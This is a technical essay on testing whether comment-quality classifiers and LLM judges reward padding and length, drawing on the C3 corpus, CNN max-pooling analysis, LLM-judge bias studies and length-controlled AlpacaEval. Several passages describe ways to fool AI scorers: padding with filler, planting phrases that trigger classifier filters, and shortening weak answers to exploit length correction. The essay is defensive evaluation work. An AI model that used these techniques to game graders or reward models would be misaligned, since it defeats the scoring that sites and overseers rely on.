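With five raters per version, 100 comments need 1,000 judgements, which would cost $80 before fees at C3's rate of 8 cents. If about a third of the verdicts are favourable, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points, and somewhat more if a few raters make most of the judgements. An audit of this size should detect a ten-point effect but could easily miss a three-point one. Any extra money is better spent on more comments than on more raters per comment, because padding will fit some comments more naturally than others.

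If the difference is close to zero, the labels probably don't reward the kinds of padding in the audit, and the builder can move on to testing the model. If it is negative, the raters penalize padding, but a model may not have learned to do the same from training data with few padded comments.

### If the raters do reward padding

The cheapest remedy is to give raters new instructions to judge what a comment adds, with an example of a short constructive comment next to a long empty one. Crowdsourcing platforms also mix in test questions with known answers to remove careless workers, and some of these questions can use padded comments. It is unclear how much these measures would help. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a proposal to train essay raters on texts of varying length at every score level, but they also cite two studies in which experienced raters' scores were slightly more closely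 related to length than novices' scores were.

Another option is to replace the single verdict with narrower questions. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) asked crowd workers a yes-or-no question about each aspect of an argument's quality, so that they didn't have to remember the aspects from the guidelines. Padding still affected the answers to all four narrow questions in the NeurIPS trial, especially the one about completeness. Questions that a rater can answer by pointing at the text are probably safer. C3 already asked whether a comment provides evidence, and a new form could also require the rater to highlight it.

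Checklists may also miss some differences in quality. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers picked the better text 67% of the time when comparing texts directly, but their scores on detailed criteria ranked it higher only 54% of the time. Part of that gap may come from length, because the better text was nearly always longer.

Expert labels cost the most, so it makes sense to buy them first for long comments that the crowd passed and for those it was split on. Expertise alone doesn't guarantee that labelers won't reward padding, since the NeurIPS evaluators were experts too. The moderators should take the audit before the site pays them to relabel anything.

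A builder collecting new data can also limit the length of the texts. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) did so to make its quality labels less dependent on length. But a model trained on such data may handle long arguments badly, and its training data would not include the kind of long comments an attacker might send to a live site.

Whichever remedy the builder chooses, it is worth repeating the audit on fresh comments before relabelling the whole corpus.

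## Measuring how far a model relies on length

Even if padding doesn't fool raters, a model trained on their labels can still learn to rely on length, so its builder has to test the model too. The easiest test is to compare it with a model given only each comment's length. Checking which comments the model gets wrong is more informative, and scoring the same comments with and without padding is the most informative.

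### A baseline that sees only length

For *Classifying Constructive Comments*, Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues trained a separate linear support vector machine on each of several groups of features. This type of classifier gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. The length features were the number of words, the number of sentences, the average word length and the average number of words per sentence. They also trained three neural networks on the text itself. The biLSTM processes a comment word by word in both directions, the convolutional neural network (CNN) detects short phrases, and BERT relates every word to every other.

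| What the model used | F1 on the C3 test set |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.93 |
| Text quality (readability, signs of personal experience, counts of spelling mistakes, capitals and punctuation) | 0.90 |
| Content quality (Perspective scores for coherence, lack of substance and spam) | 0.88 |
| Words and short phrases | 0.82 |
| Argumentation (connectives, reasoning verbs and similar) | 0.76 |
| Number of named entities, such as people and places | 0.73 |
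| Toxicity | 0.67 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.60 |
| All features together | 0.91 |
| biLSTM | 0.93 |
| CNN | 0.92 |
| BERT | 0.93 |

The test set has about 2,400 comments, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.01. Length alone performed about as well as the three networks. It also did at least as well as the full feature set, which includes length, so the other features added nothing measurable.

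This doesn't prove that BERT counts words. One model could reach 0.93 by recognising arguments and another by measuring length, and F1 would be the same for both. If the length baseline had scored 0.75, a model with 0.93 would have to be using something else as well. When the two scores are equal, F1 can't show whether the model takes any notice of content. (The length model did worse on comments from other sites, but so did the networks.)

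Deleting the word count wouldn't remove length from a model, because other features carry it too. The text-quality group has no word count, yet it scored 0.90. Some of that may be real quality, but even the readability score is less independent of length than it looks. It is the SMOG index mentioned earlier:

SMOG = 1.043 × √(30 × words of three or more syllables ÷ sentences) + 3.13

The SMOG readability score depends on the ratio of long words to sentences, although Kolhatkar and colleagues describe it as a function of the comment's length. Pasting the same comment in twice therefore leaves the score unchanged. The score goes up when sentences get longer, because a longer sentence has room for more long words. A comment with six long words in three sentences scores 11.2, and replacing the full stops with commas to make one sentence raises the score to 17.1.

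Software can also make a feature depend on length in a cruder way. According to *Calculate statistical features from text*, the guide to the Python readability library textstat, the SMOG formula was calibrated on samples of 30 sentences, and the library needs at least three sentences to give a result. If a builder's code records a missing result as zero, the SMOG feature mostly separates comments of one or two sentences from the rest. Each feature's correlation with word count is worth computing before anyone describes a model as independent of length.

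### Which comments the model gets wrong

Kolhatkar and colleagues looked at each model's errors to measure how far it relied on length. They decided that correlating the model's scores with word count over the whole test set was not enough, because the true labels correlate with length, so an accurate model's scores will too.

| Model | Mean words, false positives | Mean words, false negatives | Gap in words | Correlation of score with length, errors only |
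|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 59 | 49 | 10 | 0.32 |
| BERT | 49 | 37 | 12 | 0.56 |
| Feature-based | 63 | 42 | 21 | 0.75 |
| biLSTM | 69 | 45 | 24 | 0.76 |

For all four models, the poor comments that passed (false positives) were longer on average than the good comments that failed (false negatives), as would happen if the models used length as a shortcut. The evidence is stronger than the small gaps suggest, because poor comments in C3 tend to be shorter than constructive ones. A model that made mistakes at random would therefore have shorter false positives than false negatives, and even the CNN's ten-word gap is in the opposite direction.

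The CNN does best on both measures, but its gap is only two words smaller than BERT's, while its correlation is much lower. The correlation also depends on how much the errors vary in length, and BERT's probably varied less. An F1 of 0.91 to 0.93 on this test set implies roughly 180 to 235 errors per model. With samples of that size, the CNN's correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.44 and BERT's from 0.45 to 0.65. The difference between these two trained networks is therefore probably real, although retraining them from a different random start could change both figures.

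Kolhatkar and colleagues interpret the longer false positives as over-dependence on length. That may be right, but a model that gave length exactly the weight it deserves as one sign of quality among several would show the same pattern. Its false positives would be poor comments with misleading signs of quality, and since length is one of those signs, they would tend to be long. Even a model that scored comments only on the reasons they contain would be affected, since a long poor comment is more likely to include a stray "because". No particular gap or correlation separates a sound model from a faulty one, so the figures are better for comparing models on the same test set than for passing or failing one of them.

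The misclassified comments may also be too short to matter much to an attacker. They average between 37 and 69 words, while a 20-word comment with 80 words of padding has 100. Most real comments of that length in C3 are probably constructive, so the models were rarely tested on long, poor ones.

Average accuracy can also hide where a model fails. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) sorts its test texts by length into six equal groups and reports accuracy for each class within each group. Models trained on short examples of one class and long examples of the other lost accuracy on texts whose length did not match their class. For a comment-quality classifier, the accuracy figures that matter most are those for the shortest constructive comments and the longest poor ones.

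A harsher version of the test keeps only the comments whose length suggests the wrong label. Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022) ran this test on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks for Transformer Encoder Models*. They trained it to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews, but removed most of the long positive reviews and short negative ones from the training data. They varied how many they removed to control how much the two classes overlapped in length. Then they tested each model on ordinary reviews, on reviews whose length matched the pattern in training, and on reviews whose length reversed it.

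| Overlap in length between the classes in training | Accuracy, ordinary reviews | Accuracy, length matches training | Accuracy, length reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (original data) | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| 50% | 75% | 99% | 43% |
| 25% | 64% | 100% | 19% |
| 0% | 56% | 100% | 0% |

The last model had learned almost nothing but length, yet a builder who tested it on data with the same skew as the training set would have seen perfect accuracy. Results were similar on Amazon reviews and, at zero overlap, for a larger RoBERTa and two other transformers. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the effects are far too large to be explained by variation between runs. On the original data, the reversed test found almost no loss, so it doesn't raise false alarms when length and label are nearly unrelated.

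For C3, a reversed test set would contain the short constructive comments and the long poor ones. A model that only counted words would score near zero on it. The existing test set would supply fewer than 200 such comments, because a model using length alone already classifies the rest correctly. Some will have doubtful labels, since about a tenth of C3 had no clear consensus, so even a good model should do worse on the reversed set than on the whole test set.

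### The paired padding test

All these checks use texts as people wrote them, in which length usually changes together with content. A paired padding test changes the length deliberately. The builder adds padding to a comment and compares the classifier's scores for the original and padded versions. The NeurIPS trial used the same idea with reviewers instead of a model, but here the builder doesn't need to assign versions at random, because scoring one version doesn't affect the classifier's score for the other.

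Researchers have taken a similar approach with reward models, which score a language model's answers and are usually trained on human preferences. *CoLD* (2025) deals with reward models that grade individual steps in a mathematical solution. It separates the effect of a step's length from that of its correctness by estimating how the score would change if length varied while correctness stayed fixed. Ordinary data doesn't show this directly, because longer steps also differ from shorter ones in other ways.

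Testing can also show that a model relies on length less than it seemed to. *RATE* (2024) rewrites texts to change one attribute and compares the scores. Its estimates differed substantially from those obtained by comparing existing texts with and without the attribute, and the apparent length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

Two measurements are enough for a basic test. Write s(x) for the log-odds of "constructive" that the model gives to comment x:

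score change = s(padded comment) − s(original comment)

flip rate = poor comments that the model labels poor without padding but constructive with it ÷ all poor comments that it labels poor without padding

The flip rate measures the attack's success against a fixed threshold, but it misses gains too small to cross the threshold, which the score change includes. Log-odds are a better unit for the score change than probabilities, because probabilities bunch together near 0 and 1. A rise from 2% to 12% looks much smaller than a rise from 50% to 87%, but both add 1.9 to the log-odds.

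A score change after padding still needs something to compare it with. One control is to add the same number of words of real content, such as a reason with evidence, to the same poor comments. Their scores should rise, and by much more than with padding. Another is to pad comments that are already constructive. They have gained nothing for readers, so their scores should stay the same or fall slightly. Here is an invented result for a model that has learned part of the shortcut:

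| Comments and addition | Mean score change | Labels that change |
|---|---|---|
| 200 poor comments, 80 words of padding | +1.1 | 60 become constructive (30%) |
| The same 200, 80 words of reasons and evidence | +2.4 | 130 become constructive (65%) |
| 200 constructive comments, 80 words of padding | +0.9 | 2 become poor (1%) |

The flip rate is 30%, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200), or about 6 percentage points. Empty words raised the score nearly half as much as a real argument of the same length. Padding helped good comments almost as much as poor ones, so this model seems to reward added text regardless of the original comment's quality. If the real content had also raised the score by only 1.1, the model would be measuring little more than length. If neither addition had changed the score, the builder should check whether the model cuts off its input before the added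 words.

This test can reuse the pairs from the label audit, since a second person has already checked that the padding contains no new reasons or facts. Reusing them also shows whether the problem comes mainly from the labels or from training. If padding raises the share of constructive verdicts by 5 points among raters and by 30 points in the model, most of the problem came from training, and relabelling would do little to fix it.

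A builder can test several amounts of padding, such as 20, 40, 80 and 160 words, to see whether the score keeps climbing or levels off. It also helps to vary the padding's position, which matters for models with an input limit, and its kind, since the kinds described earlier may have very different effects. An attacker needs only one kind that works, so the builder should also report how many comments flip under at least one kind.

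On a site that ranks comments, a padded comment may cross the threshold and still not get noticed. The builder can put each padded comment into an old thread and count how many reach the first page.

A language model can write the padding cheaply. *RATE* spent about $60 on rewriting 25,000 film reviews and then rewriting the rewrites. But a rewrite can change more than intended. In one of *RATE*'s examples, a text that began with a vowel and contained typos had a reward of −7.6. After a rewrite to make it begin with a consonant, the reward rose to −5.6, as if the vowel had lowered it by two points. A second rewrite restored the vowel, but the reward stayed at −5.6 because the first rewrite had also corrected the typos. The same could happen to a badly spelled comment if a model rewrites all of it to make it longer. Adding text without changing the original words avoids most of this problem.

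### Do convolutional networks resist padding?

Kolhatkar and colleagues conclude from the error table that CNNs do not learn to depend on length, but they did not run a paired padding test. They attribute this result to how a CNN summarises a comment, and they recommend CNNs for products that highlight constructive comments.

Their CNN, as the appendix to *Classifying Constructive Comments* describes it, turns each word into a list of 300 numbers. It has 384 filters, with 128 each for phrases of three, four and five words. A filter is a pattern of numbers that gives a high value when it meets phrases of a certain sort. It slides along the comment, and global max-pooling keeps only its highest value. A final layer then combines the 384 results. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, set out the arithmetic for a network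 of this type. With two classes, it comes to:

p_j(x) = the highest value that filter j gives to any phrase in comment x, or 0 if that is negative

log-odds of "constructive" = b + w_1 p_1(x) + w_2 p_2(x) + … + w_384 p_384(x)

Now someone appends a text y to the comment. Every phrase in x is still there. The only new ones are those in y and the few that straddle the join, so for each filter:

p_j(x + y) = the largest of p_j(x), p_j(y) and p_j(join)

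Each pooled value stays the same or rises, and it rises only if some of the new text matches that filter better than anything in the original.

If the attacker repeats the comment word for word, the only new phrases in y are those that span the join between the copies. There are two of three words, three of four words and four of five words, and any of these could change the score by chance. A third copy adds no new phrases, because its join is the same as the previous one. So verbatim repetition barely changes the score of a max-pooled CNN, even though it doubles or triples the word count.

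Varied filler is different. A toy example, with all numbers invented, uses a network with three filters and b = 0, and a comment that calls other readers clueless without giving a reason.

| Phrases the filter responds to | Weight | Value in the comment | Value in the filler | Value after padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "because of the" | +1.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| "according to the" | +0.9 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
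| "you people are" | −1.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Before padding, the log-odds are −1.48, a probability of 19%. Adding filler that contains "because of the" and "according to the", but no actual reason or source, raises the log-odds to 1.07, or 74%. The insult still counts in full, since max-pooling does not dilute it. Filler can lower the score if it triggers filters with negative weights, but an attacker who can see which comments rank well has some chance of finding phrases that trigger filters with positive weights.

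As filler is added, the score should rise at first and then level off, because more of the same filler has no further effect once it has strongly triggered a filter.

Length can affect the pooled values even without well-chosen phrases. A longer comment gives each filter more phrases to compare, so the highest value tends to be higher. If the values were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest would average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean for 20 phrases, 2.5 for 100 and 2.7 for 200. Phrases in a real comment aren't independent, but the highest value should still rise with length. The CNN could learn to roughly estimate length from its 384 pooled values, which may be part of why its errors still correlate with length at 0.32.

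Many of these weak matches may not affect the result. On film reviews, Jacovi and colleagues set about 44% of the pooled values to zero, those below a threshold for each filter, without losing accuracy. But their network classified reviews as positive or negative, and length is probably a poor predictor of that. Training on C3 is more likely to give the weak matches some weight.

They also found that an unnatural phrase can score higher on a filter than any real one. In a network trained on electronics reviews, one filter gave "still working perfect" a value of 6.4, the highest for any phrase that people had written. The nonsense phrase "saves delight invaluable" would get 9.0. Since max-pooling keeps only a filter's highest value, wherever it occurs, one planted phrase is enough to set that filter's output. Anyone with a copy of the model could therefore add a few chosen words instead of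 padding the text, much as spammers did with good words.

The closest published experiment to a paired padding test of max-pooling used biLSTMs rather than CNNs. In *Why and when should you pool?*, Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020) trained models on film reviews and Amazon product reviews, then added random Wikipedia sentences to the reviews. Accuracy fell sharply for a plain biLSTM and for one that averaged its values over all the words. It held up much better with max-pooling and with attention, a weighted average in which the model learns which words matter. But these models predicted sentiment or product category, so the Wikipedia text didn't favor any particular answer and could only dilute the review. In a comment-quality classifier, formal and informative filler may look like quality. Max-pooling's resistance to irrelevant text is useful, but it doesn't show that max-pooling resists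 filler that resembles good writing.

The claim is weaker still for transformers. BERT's errors had a correlation of 0.56 with length, although Kolhatkar and colleagues group transformers with CNNs as robust in their introduction, because both represent a comment in a way that does not depend directly on its length. A fixed-size representation can still carry information about length. When Baillargeon and Lamontagne trained the parts of RoBERTa separately on their skewed reviews, the main layers, which build its representation of the text, were enough on their own to produce 100% accuracy when length matched the training pattern and 0% when the pattern was reversed.

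The C3 results suggest that this CNN depended less on length than the other three models, but they cover only unpadded comments from one newspaper. A CNN is worth including among the candidates, since using it lowered F1 by at most 0.01, but the paired padding test is still necessary. For a CNN, the test should include varied filler as well as repetition, because a model that ignores repeated sentences may still reward new ones.

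## Using a language model to score comments

A site can prompt a general language model to rate each comment instead of training a classifier, and more sites may do so now that Perspective is closing. The site needs no labelled comments to start, and it can change what it rewards by editing the prompt. But if the model uses length as a sign of quality, that bias comes from training data the site can't inspect, so the site has to find it by testing.

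### How the scoring works

The simplest prompt contains the comment, a scale and a sentence on what to judge. A rubric prompt also breaks the quality being judged into parts. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) compares the two kinds of prompt on tasks such as rating toxicity. In *Beyond Likes* (2025), GPT-4o scored forum posts from 0 to 10 on each of three dimensions, then gave a composite score and explained it.

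The model can also compare two comments and pick the better one. A thread of 500 comments has 124,750 possible pairs, so a site would more likely compare each comment with a few fixed examples. It should run each comparison in both orders, because some models favour the text in one position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that the small model Qwen 3 8B picked the text in the same position about 69% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no such bias.

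Most research on LLM judges uses comparisons between chatbot answers, so it is only indirect evidence about single scores for comments.

### Why length may still count

Companies tune chat models partly by training them to write answers that a reward model scores highly. If the people whose choices trained the reward model tended to prefer longer answers, the chat model can inherit that preference. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which rewarding length alone reproduced much of the gain from training with a reward model.

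This explains why chat models write long answers, but it is less clear that it also makes them rate long answers highly. Even reward models don't all favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. One picked the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was wordy and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise.

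### Measurements on recent judges

Zheng and colleagues tested LLM judges with padded, repetitive answers in 2023, and researchers have since treated a preference for longer answers as a known fault of these judges. Newer results are mixed.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 50 questions and then expand the answers without adding facts. The answers averaged 64 words before expansion and 178 after. Between April and June 2025, five judges compared the two versions of each answer. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. A fair judge would call every pair a tie and score zero.

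| Judge | Plain prompt | Prompt with reasoning and a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 |

With 50 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of up to 0.28, so under the plain prompt only Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured length. Also, 16 of the supposed expansions were shorter than the originals, though Soumik scored those by their actual length. All five judges could detect real content. When Soumik cut thorough answers to about 40% of their length, every judge chose the full version at least 88% of the time.

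The more elaborate prompt told the judge to reason step by step and score five criteria, including completeness. It raised the preference for length in four of the five judges. Most of these changes could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the prompt reduced the preference. On ordinary chatbot answers, the same prompt raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts from 58% to 69.5%. A prompt can therefore make a judge more accurate on average without making it harder to fool with padding.

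Formatting had an even larger effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer in Markdown, with headings and bullet points, to the same content in plain prose. Two human annotators chose the Markdown version only 57% of the time. A forum that lets commenters use Markdown should strip the formatting before scoring.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length effect. They had 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge existing answers from MT-Bench, a standard set of 2,391 comparisons, and correlated the verdicts with the difference in length between the answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, including the three that scored highest in Soumik's test.

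Those correlations are oddly small. Even a fair judge's verdicts should correlate somewhat with length, and with this many pairs chance alone would often produce 0.01 or 0.02. The calculation may be hiding an effect. The answers also contained no deliberate padding. Norman and colleagues caution that they used a single prompt and that the bias may persist on other tasks.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) reports a smaller test in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, compared answers with copies that repeated some of their sentences. The model chose the padded copy in 7.5% of 40 English judgements and 25% of 40 Hindi ones. Each set came from only ten original answers, so the gap between languages is uncertain, but a site that takes comments in several languages should test each language.

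### When longer text scores lower

Longer text doesn't always score higher. Zhang and colleagues audited six metrics that grade machine translations. Four of them use a language model to list the errors in a translation and subtract points for each. The researchers started with a short passage of professional translation, which they assumed was free of errors, and added the next four passages from the same document. The five passages together scored lower than the first alone on all six metrics and in all ten languages, by 1.5 to 13.5 points on a 100-point scale.

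They also compared longer and shorter translations of the same text, using 1,759 pairs that two professional annotators had judged equal in quality. A grader with no length preference would favour the shorter version 50% of the time. Two small language models came close to that, but Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the shorter version only about 41% of the time. So language models gave lower scores to text that contained more material, but at least one favoured wordier versions of the same material.

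How a site builds its score may matter as much as which model it uses. A longer comment has more chances to gain points if the model counts reasons, and more chances to lose points if the model subtracts for each fault. Switching from the first kind of prompt to the second could therefore replace a bias towards padding with a bias against detailed comments, and the site would not notice either bias without measuring it.

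### The closest test to a padded comment

There seems to be no published padding test on news comments scored by a language model. The closest is in Walsh and Ivan's *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (2026), which studied a system that grades students' short exam answers about difficult situations, such as two friends clashing over a group project. GPT-5 models check each answer for features of a good response, such as a suggestion for resolving the conflict, and a regression converts these into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan added text to 545 answers and rescored them.

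| Added text | Mean words | Mean score | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | – |
| A copy of the answer | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill under test | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

The effect size is the change in score relative to the spread of scores, and 0.2 is usually considered small. Restating the scenario, which is much like restating a news article, did not raise scores. Duplication lowered them. Walsh and Ivan were repeating a test by Ravindran and Choi, who had found that duplication added 0.93 points on a six-point scale with an older kind of grader.

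The stock sentence is more worrying than the average score suggests. When Walsh and Ivan added it, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.17 to 1.02, a larger fall than in their other padding tests. This suggests that the weakest answers, which an attacker would pad, gained the most.

Both researchers work for the company that runs the exam. Their system was trained on thousands of human-scored answers, so a site that only writes a prompt for a language model can't assume the same resistance to padding. They also tested one fixed kind of text at a time, but an attacker could have another language model write filler to suit each comment.

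The paired padding test needs two changes to work on a prompted model. The builder should score each version several times, because the model may give the same comment different scores, and repeat the test regularly, because providers sometimes update hosted models without notice. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) offers automatic tests for LLM judges, including some that vary length.

### Scoring each rubric item separately

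As with human raters, narrow questions may be safer than an overall rating, and they can be based on the characteristics in C3. The site can ask the model whether the comment gives evidence for a claim and, in a separate call, whether it proposes a solution. It can also require the model to quote the words that justify a "yes", then use software to check that they appear in the comment. Eighty words of generic filler would fail this check because they contain no solution to quote. The prompt should also include the article, or the model may credit the commenter with evidence that came from the journalist.

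The site then has to combine the answers. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for peer reviews, splits a review into single comments, rates each from 0 to 2 on five qualities, such as justification and tone, and averages the results. Suppose a news comment makes one point worth 8 out of 10, and the writer adds three polite, empty sentences that each earn 2 for tone and 0 for everything else. The total rises from 8 to 14, while the average falls from 8 to 3.5.

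Adding up the scores of a comment's sentences rewards padding. Averaging them penalizes padding, but it also penalizes an honest commenter who follows a strong point with a weaker one. Another option is to take the highest score any sentence gets on each item, so that empty sentences neither help nor hurt. Tone needs the lowest score instead, since one polite sentence shouldn't cancel an insult.

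Soumik's rubric prompt doesn't show whether this works, because the judge scored all the criteria in one call and gave its verdict separately. The exam system is closer to this design, and it resisted most of the padding.

*An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment* (Zhou, Farag and Vlachos, 2024) tested whether a similar design avoids a different shortcut. GPT-4 labelled dialogues for features such as counterarguments, name-calling and politeness, and a simple regression made predictions from these labels and some automatic word counts. In one task, the models predicted how open-minded people would be towards opposing views after discussing Brexit, vaccination or veganism. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, first for all topics together and then within each topic.

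| Model | All topics | Brexit | Vaccination | Veganism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on word vectors (GloVe) | 0.393 | −0.036 | 0.043 | 0.107 |
| Fine-tuned transformer (Longformer) | 0.369 | 0.011 | 0.058 | −0.005 |
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 0.311 | 0.438 | 0.054 | 0.244 |
| GPT-4 features with regression | 0.380 | 0.409 | 0.385 | 0.350 |

The first two models had learned to recognise the topic and predict its average score, which worked only when the topics were mixed. The regression on GPT-4's features still worked within every topic. GPT-4o with a direct prompt did well on Brexit but poorly on vaccination.

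This is encouraging for rubric scoring, but the shortcut was topic rather than length, and the texts were whole dialogues. Anyone adapting the design for comments should leave out word count, which was one of the features. GPT-4's labels also need checking. Zhou and colleagues inspected 100 turns of dialogue and found the labels correct 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the feature.

### Summarising a comment before scoring it

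A site could also have the model list a comment's separate claims and reasons, then score that list in another call. The first step should remove most repetition and filler. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on comments. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes the nearest method, ConCISE, which estimates how redundant an answer is by compressing it and checking that the meaning survives.

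The main risk is that the summary is better than the comment. A model might turn a vague complaint into a clear argument or supply a reason the writer never gave. It might also drop details of personal stories, which C3's workers valued. Telling the model to extract the writer's own words should limit both problems. The builder can then check that padded and unpadded versions of a comment get similar scores, and that the scores still agree with human labels.

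*Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) measures how much new, relevant information a text adds, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). Irrelevant or repeated padding barely changed the score, while new relevant text, taken from other answers to the same prompt, raised it much more. A comment assembled from other people's comments would therefore probably score well too, so a site would still need duplicate detection.

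### Correcting comparisons for length

Statistical correction leaves the judge alone and adjusts its verdicts afterwards. The best-known example comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Chatbots could raise their win rate by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, modelled the verdicts with a separate term for length:

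log-odds that chatbot m beats baseline b = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh((length of m's answer − length of b's answer) ÷ s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

Here θ is each chatbot's general quality, φ is how strongly the verdicts depend on length, and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, γ_x, which may affect the two chatbots differently. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. After fitting the model, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length.

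For example, if the quality difference is −0.4, φ is 1, and the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.76. If we ignore the last term, the log-odds are 0.36, which means a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is 40%.

The correction worked well on AlpacaEval. Depending on whether GPT-4 Turbo was told to be concise or detailed, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

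It also made a new attack possible. Cutting a chatbot's weak answers very short makes the model attribute their losses to length. The attack raised one win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, and a penalty that keeps φ small reduced it only to 12.2%.

The bigger obstacle for a comment site is that the method needs many texts from each writer. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method requires both long and short answers from every chatbot, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. A comment has only one length, so no set of verdicts on it can separate its quality from its length.

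The paired padding test gives a better estimate of φ than estimating one value from all of a site's comments. Longer comments usually contain more reasons, and a correction based on all comments would take away credit for those too. If 80 words of filler raise the average score by 0.4 points in the test, the site can subtract 0.005 points per word. A long comment with real arguments then loses only the points that filler of the same length would have added, provided that filler adds about as much to good comments as to poor ones. If an attacker's padding raises scores more than the test filler did, the attacker keeps the difference.

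## Training a model so that length alone does not help

A site that trains its own classifier can use length-controlled training to try to keep it from rewarding comments just for being long. The site can choose or weight the training comments so that length alone does not predict the label, or correct the classifier's scores afterwards to remove the effect of length. Most research on this concerns reward models for chatbots, but one large news site has dealt with the problem on real comments.

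### The competition at Yahoo! JAPAN News

On Yahoo! JAPAN News, a popular article can draw thousands of comments, but its page shows only three at first. The company wanted a model to rank them by constructiveness. It started from a collection that Fujita, Kobayashi and Okumura (2019) describe in *Dataset Creation for Ranking Constructive News Comments*. Ten crowd workers judged each training comment, and the number who called it constructive became its score. The comments had between 10 and 125 characters. (Japanese fits more into a character than English does, so 125 characters is very roughly 50 or 60 English words.)

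The cap on comment length caused problems later. *A Case Study of In-House Competition for Ranking Constructive Comments* (Kobayashi, Taguchi and colleagues, 2021) reports that in early experiments, long comments tended to be wrongly judged constructive. The paper does not explain why. One possible reason is that its baseline model multiplies each word's count by a weight and adds up the results, so a 400-character comment can collect about three times as many positive weights as any comment in the original data. The team also tried dividing the counts by the comment's length, which would have limited this effect, but raw counts gave better rankings.

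The team responded by collecting the missing long comments, of 126 to 400 characters, from the same articles and having crowd workers label them in the same way. This added about 9,900 long comments to the 49,215 short ones. Eight employees then competed for six weeks to build the best ranking model. They submitted 14 models by the deadline and four more afterwards.

The competition scored the models by normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which compares a model's order with the best possible one. For the top k comments under an article:

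DCG = sum over positions i = 1 to k of (2^(votes for the comment in position i) − 1) ÷ log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG of the model's order ÷ DCG of the best order

The division makes lower positions count for less, and the power of two makes a comment with many votes worth far more than one with few. Take three comments with 8, 6 and 2 votes, which are worth 255, 63 and 3. The best order gives a total of 255 + 39.7 + 1.5 = 296.2. Swapping the top two lowers the total to 225.4, an NDCG of 0.76, while swapping the bottom two lowers the NDCG only to 0.97. The competition averaged NDCG over all values of k and expressed it as a percentage.

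The organisers also calculated NDCG on long comments alone, using 917 comments on 305 articles, to discourage "sloppy methods" that treat long comments as constructive.

| Model | NDCG, all comments | NDCG, long comments only |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 81.63 | 86.74 |
| Model-4 | 83.60 | 82.15 |
| Model-11 | 83.35 | 88.34 |
| Model-14 | 82.53 | 88.77 |
| Model-17 | 83.86 | 88.24 |

Model-4 had the best overall score at the deadline, but it ranked long comments worse than the baseline did. It represents a comment as the average of its word embeddings, so it probably takes little account of length. However, averaging over many words may also make good and bad long comments harder to tell apart.

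The two columns aren't comparable. The long-comment test had only three comments per article on average, and with so few, even a random order can score fairly well. The test also compares long comments only with other long ones, so a model could give them all the same bonus without changing its score on this test. Only the overall figure would reflect such a bonus, and long comments make up just a sixth of the data.

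Three experts from the comment service also ranked the lists from four methods for each of 104 articles, judging which list the service should provide. This is a broader question than which list is most constructive. Kobayashi and colleagues do not say whether the experts knew which method had produced each list. Even if they did not, a list of very long comments would have been easy to recognise.

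| Ranking method | Mean rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Baseline constructiveness model | 1.77 |
| Longest first | 2.20 |
| Likes and dislikes, already in use on the site | 2.61 |
| Newest first | 3.42 |

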